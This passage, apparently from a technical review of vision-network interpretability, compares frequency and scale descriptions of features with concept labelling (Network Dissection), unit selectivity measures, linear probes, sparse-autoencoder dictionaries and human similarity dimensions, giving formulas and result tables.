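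After controlling for size, Singal found that tokens from partly hidden objects were grouped together as well as tokens from fully visible ones. The probe correctly rejected token pairs from two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than pairs from objects of different classes. With a simple measure of token similarity, the gap was only 5 to 6 points, so the trained probe relied more on class than similarity alone would predict.

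This confusion matters for a frequency description because a feature map that is high wherever a dog appears can be identical for one long dog and for two dogs standing nose to tail. The map's spectrum and the scale of the region it covers are then identical too. Telling whether there is one animal or two requires comparing tokens on the two halves, and these networks make that distinction less reliably than they tell a dog from a chair.

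## Descriptions by concept labels, learned dictionaries and human judgements

Besides using frequency and scale, researchers describe features by naming the labelled thing that a unit responds to, splitting a layer's activity into a learned dictionary of patterns, or looking for dimensions that explain which objects people find similar. These descriptions can refer directly to an animal or to the border of an object. They must still predict responses to new images, and stay accurate both when images match in everything the description mentions and when researchers intervene on the thing described.

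### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of units. They merged several image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials or labelled whole images as textures or scenes, and added a colour name for every pixel. They tested each unit against the 1,197 concepts in the merged set, called Broden.

For each unit, the method finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold. If M is the marked region and L the region with a given label, the score is their overlap,

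IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|, summed over images.

The unit receives the label with the highest score and counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

This minimum is low, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area. It has to be low partly because the fixed threshold marks only about 0.5% of the pixels for each unit. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a unit whose marked pixels all fall within the concept can score only about 0.1.

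In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for parts and objects appeared in the fifth. Versions trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the automatic labels described the image regions that most strongly activated each unit in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. The table covers only units that people could interpret. Its third column shows how often a second group of people accepted the labels written by the first group.

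| Convolutional layer | Units that people could interpret | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where frequency and orientation describe units best. Broden has 11 colours and 47 textures but no labels for particular frequencies or orientations, so none of its labels correctly describes a Gabor filter. The method labelled one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Measuring the unit's response to images of window blinds would help to decide between the two.

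Labels also capture something that a layer's spectrum misses. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channel values at each position of the fifth layer and applied a random rotation Q, which replaces each value with a mixture of all of them. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The feature-map spectrum summed over channels doesn't change at all. If F(ω) holds the channels' Fourier coefficients at frequency ω, then

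Σ |(QF(ω))_i|² = Σ |F_i(ω)|², summed over channels i,

because a rotation preserves length. A layer whose units have recognisable meanings can therefore have exactly the same total spectrum as one whose units mostly don't.

### How selective the labelled units are

A unit's strongest responses may say little about the rest of its behaviour. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, using about 720,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. Precision is the share of a unit's 60 strongest images that belong to one category. Another common measure compares mean responses,

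(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other),

where μ_A is the mean response to category A and μ_other the mean response to everything else. One unit, which would count as a detector of monarch butterflies, scored 0.98 for precision and 0.92 on the comparison of means.

Both measures can be high for a poor detector. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to 10% of monarchs and 0.5% of other images, and not at all to the rest. The comparison of means gives 0.90, although the unit misses nine monarchs in ten. Gale and colleagues therefore also used informedness,

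recall + specificity − 1,

where recall is the share of the category's images above a threshold and specificity is the share of other images below it. At the best threshold, the butterfly unit scored 0.82, but about 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else.

The 99% is high partly because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch. Even a unit that responded to 95% of monarchs and only 1% of other images would be wrong for about 86% of the images above its threshold. A stricter measure that avoids this problem is the share of a category's images that excite the unit more than every image outside the category. A perfect detector scores 1, and the best unit that Gale and colleagues found scored 0.08. A single unusual photograph can greatly lower this score, but allowing 5% of the images above the threshold to be errors gave similar results.

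Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three network and training combinations. The units' precision for bus categories was 0, 0.27 and 0.53. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus in a picture labelled as something else counts as an error, but this is unlikely to explain a precision of zero. They conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are only weakly correlated with the named object. In that case, the label predicts the units' responses poorly, and a frequency description might do better or worse depending on the unknown feature.

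### Reading a concept at different depths

A concept may also be spread across many units, and labels for single units would then miss it. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes at several depths of a ResNet-18 to recognise two concepts. One was "snake", which combined 17 ImageNet categories. The other was a transition from fine to coarse detail, with examples taken from the photographs that most strongly activated the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

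The snake probes became more accurate with every step in depth. The frequency probes were most accurate at middle depth and became less accurate after the third of four stages. Later layers may use the frequency transition to build other features and no longer keep it in an easily readable form, which would explain this pattern.

The evidence for the decline is weak because the frequency concept had only 20 test images, so each one changes the accuracy by five points. A simple explanation for the rise for snakes is that the network had learned to name all 17 kinds of snake, so its last layers had to separate them from other things.

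Konz and colleagues then estimated which training images had most influenced each probe. These were images with snake-like textures for the early snake probes and images of whole snakes for the deeper ones. When the researchers restricted a probe to a few units, honeycomb patterns resembling scales became prominent. The label "snake" therefore stood for different content at different depths, and texture statistics might describe the early version well. The researchers had first tried concepts from Broden, but probes trained on those images didn't work well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The choice of image collection evidently affects what a probe learns under a given name.

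### Sparse autoencoders and curves

Learned dictionaries don't need a list of concepts in advance. They rest on the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a direction across many units. A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. In the version that Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, describes, it approximates an activation vector x by

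x̂ = b + Σ z_k d_k, with z_k = max(0, w_k · (x − b) + β_k).

Each dictionary entry d_k is a unit vector, and z_k is its strength. Training adjusts the entries, the weights w_k and the constants b and β_k to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on Σ z_k, which pushes most strengths to zero.

A person has to interpret each entry in a learned dictionary, usually from photographs that activate it. The strongest examples alone can mislead, so Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled photographs from ten levels of activation. She trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to curves, but not at every orientation. The dictionary contained entries that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations.

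Gorton tested them with artificial curves of various orientations and radii. This is close to measuring a tuning curve with gratings, since two numbers specify each stimulus and the responses show which stimuli activate the entry most. The radius is even a kind of scale, but a curve isn't a single wavelet. An arc of radius R turns by s/R radians over a length s, so an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns only 14 degrees within a filter 15 pixels long, and the filter responds to it almost as it would to a straight line. A wavelet description would have to list several filters along the arc, each with the right position and a slightly different orientation, whereas an orientation and a radius give the same information in two numbers.

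Dictionaries can also separate mixed responses. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split its responses mainly among three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. The third entry grew weaker as Gorton raised the penalty on activity, which suggests it was a fault of the dictionary rather than a feature of the network. She calls the work a very early report based on examples. It doesn't test how removing a curve entry affects the network's output.

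### Borders, depth cues and "elsewhere"

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger dictionary for the last layer of DINOv2, with 32,000 entries, of which about eight are active for each token. Every entry must be a weighted average of real activations, a constraint meant to make the dictionary more stable between training runs. The dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

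To find entries relevant to a task, they trained linear models for classification, outlining objects and estimating depth, then ranked the entries by how much each contributed. They studied the depth entries by altering photographs in five ways: a local median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood), an overall blur, high-pass filtering, soft edge enhancement and a geometric warp. The table lists several kinds of entry and whether frequency and scale could describe each.

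| Entry | Reported behaviour | Could frequency and scale express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Object border | Active along outlines as different as animal ears, tower edges and sea urchin spines | Only the width of the active band |
| Frequency transition | Sensitive to blur and median filtering | Yes, with two frequencies and a direction |
| Perspective lines | Sensitive to warping and high-pass filtering | Partly: local orientations, but also where the lines converge |
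| Shadow | Sensitive mainly to median filtering | Partly: soft shading is coarse, but so is some dark paint |
| Motion blur | Active only on register tokens, which represent no particular patch | Probably, as a loss of fine detail in one direction |
| Left, right or bottom of the image | Active across the whole set of images | No, it gives position |
| "Elsewhere" | Active away from an object, but only if the object is present | No |

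Motion blur is the most promising case apart from the frequency transition. Blurring a photograph over a distance of L pixels multiplies its amplitude at f cycles per pixel along the direction of motion by |sin(πfL) / (πfL)|. With L at 8 pixels in a 224-pixel image, this completely removes the component at 28 cycles per image along that direction, while gratings that vary only at right angles to the motion keep their full amplitude. An experimenter could vary L and the direction of motion and check whether the entry's response changes with them. Fel and colleagues identified this entry by looking at examples, so the prediction has not yet been tested.

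The five alterations only partly test how the depth entries depend on frequency. They show that an entry depends on something the alteration removes, but they don't measure which frequencies it responds to most strongly. Median filtering affected both the shadow entries and the frequency-transition entries, and many entries had mixed profiles, so the three families of depth cue are less distinct than their names imply.

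The "elsewhere" entries are the hardest to describe by frequency. One is active on the grass around a rabbit but not on the rabbit, and removing the rabbit stops the activity. Fel and colleagues covered random parts of the image thousands of times and found that the rabbit had the greatest influence on the entry. The same patch of grass therefore produces different responses depending on the rest of the picture, so the patch's own frequencies alone cannot predict the response.

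The feature map's spectrum doesn't help either. Suppose a rabbit entry has a map m that is 1 on the rabbit and 0 around it. An ideal "elsewhere" entry then has the map 1 − m. Subtracting a map from a constant reverses the sign of every Fourier coefficient except the one at frequency zero, and amplitudes don't depend on sign. The two maps therefore have the same amplitude at every nonzero frequency, although one marks the rabbit and the other marks everything else. Network Dissection would also go wrong here, because it would compare the "elsewhere" entry's active region with labels such as "grass".

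Other entries respond to the object itself. *SALVE* (2025) reports entries in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer that respond mainly to one class. In the transformer, heat maps for two of these entries highlight a church building and an English springer spaniel. Like other heat maps, they don't show whether the spaniel entry responds to the dog's coat or its outline.

### Gratings and dictionary entries

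It is unclear whether anyone has measured the preferred spatial frequencies of the entries in a vision dictionary. Kitessa and Zhao measured how well a probe can read frequency from whole layers, which doesn't show how individual entries are tuned. The closest work seems to be *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), which showed gratings to several vision transformers and recorded the responses of dictionary entries. The gratings covered 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies, but the paper reports only orientation tuning and leaves spatial frequency to future work.

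For each entry, they averaged over the patch tokens, combined the phases and chose the frequency at which the entry was most selective for orientation. Most orientation-selective entries were in the early and middle layers, except in a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which kept more of them in its deeper layers. This is consistent with the idea that deeper entries need another description.

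However, a count of selective entries is a poor measure of how strongly they depend on orientation. The selectivity index first subtracts the minimum of the tuning curve. Responses of 1 + cos 2θ and 100 + cos 2θ, where θ is the orientation, therefore both become 1 + cos 2θ and score 0.5, although the second response varies by only about 2%. Networks have no noise, so even this small variation can pass the significance test.

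The same recordings could supply frequency tuning curves, but only for coarse patterns. The formula for the test frequencies gives an upper limit of 5.25 cycles per image for a transformer with 14-pixel patches and 6 for one with 16-pixel patches. Fur, fabric and most other fine textures lie well above that. Mohan and colleagues chose the limit to avoid aliasing between patches, but a token can represent fine detail within its patch, so a test of frequency tuning would need much higher frequencies.

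### Entries that change between training runs

The entries in a learned dictionary depend on random starting values, so they may differ between training runs, whereas a grating test gives the same tuning curve for a unit every time. Li tested how much this variation matters by removing entries and measuring the effect on the network.

He trained five dictionaries for each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size. He paired the entries of two dictionaries so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. He then subtracted one entry's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change δ in the output. Doing the same with the entry's partner gave a change δ′. The pair passed if

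Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25, summed over images.

| Network and layer | Entries per dictionary | Pairs that passed | Entries that passed with all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

None of the pairs passed when the second dictionary had random directions, so the matches aren't due to chance. But in the first two rows, most entries had no partner with nearly the same effect.

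Similar directions aren't enough, because two entries can point the same way and be active on different tokens. Before the remaining layers run, the error between two contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ the cosine between the two entries' strengths across all tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and overall strengths are identical (c = r = 1), the error stays below 0.25 only if ρ is above 0.875. Someone who names both entries after their direction, or after a few of their strongest photographs, could easily miss such a difference.

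These percentages don't apply directly to the dictionary of Fel and colleagues. Li trained on only 4,000 images, and his dictionaries averaged between 76 and 552 active entries per token, compared with eight in theirs. Fel and colleagues also designed their dictionary for stability, although Li cites work that attributes the stability of such dictionaries to how they are initialised and measured. Li also wanted to know whether matching entries keep the same name in both runs, but the available object labels covered too few entries to tell.

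### Visual and semantic dimensions

Researchers can find dimensions without labelling units by using people's judgements of which objects are alike. They give each object image a score on a set of dimensions and adjust the scores until the scores explain those judgements. People can then name each dimension by looking at the images that score highest on it. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) applies this approach to both people and networks and compares the results.

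Semantic dimensions, which concern what a thing is, dominated in people, while visual dimensions dominated in the networks. Many of the network dimensions were interpretable, but a direct comparison showed that they only approximated the human dimensions they seemed to match and were less consistent. Two systems can therefore both seem to have an animal dimension but rank many objects differently on it.

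The visual bias doesn't imply that frequency describes the networks' dimensions, because colour and roundness are also visual properties and neither corresponds to a frequency band. Testing a frequency description would require predicting each image's score on a dimension from its wavelet statistics, then checking the predictions on new objects.

The names of these dimensions, like those of units and dictionary entries, aren't enough to predict the response to an arbitrary image. By contrast, a Gabor's frequency, orientation, size, position and phase go into a formula that gives a linear filter's response to any image. From the label "animal", one can predict that a photograph of a dog should score higher than one of a chair, but not how much higher, or how a blurred dog or a dog-shaped chair would score. The curve entries in InceptionV1 come closer, because an orientation and a radius allow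 graded predictions, though only for images of curves.
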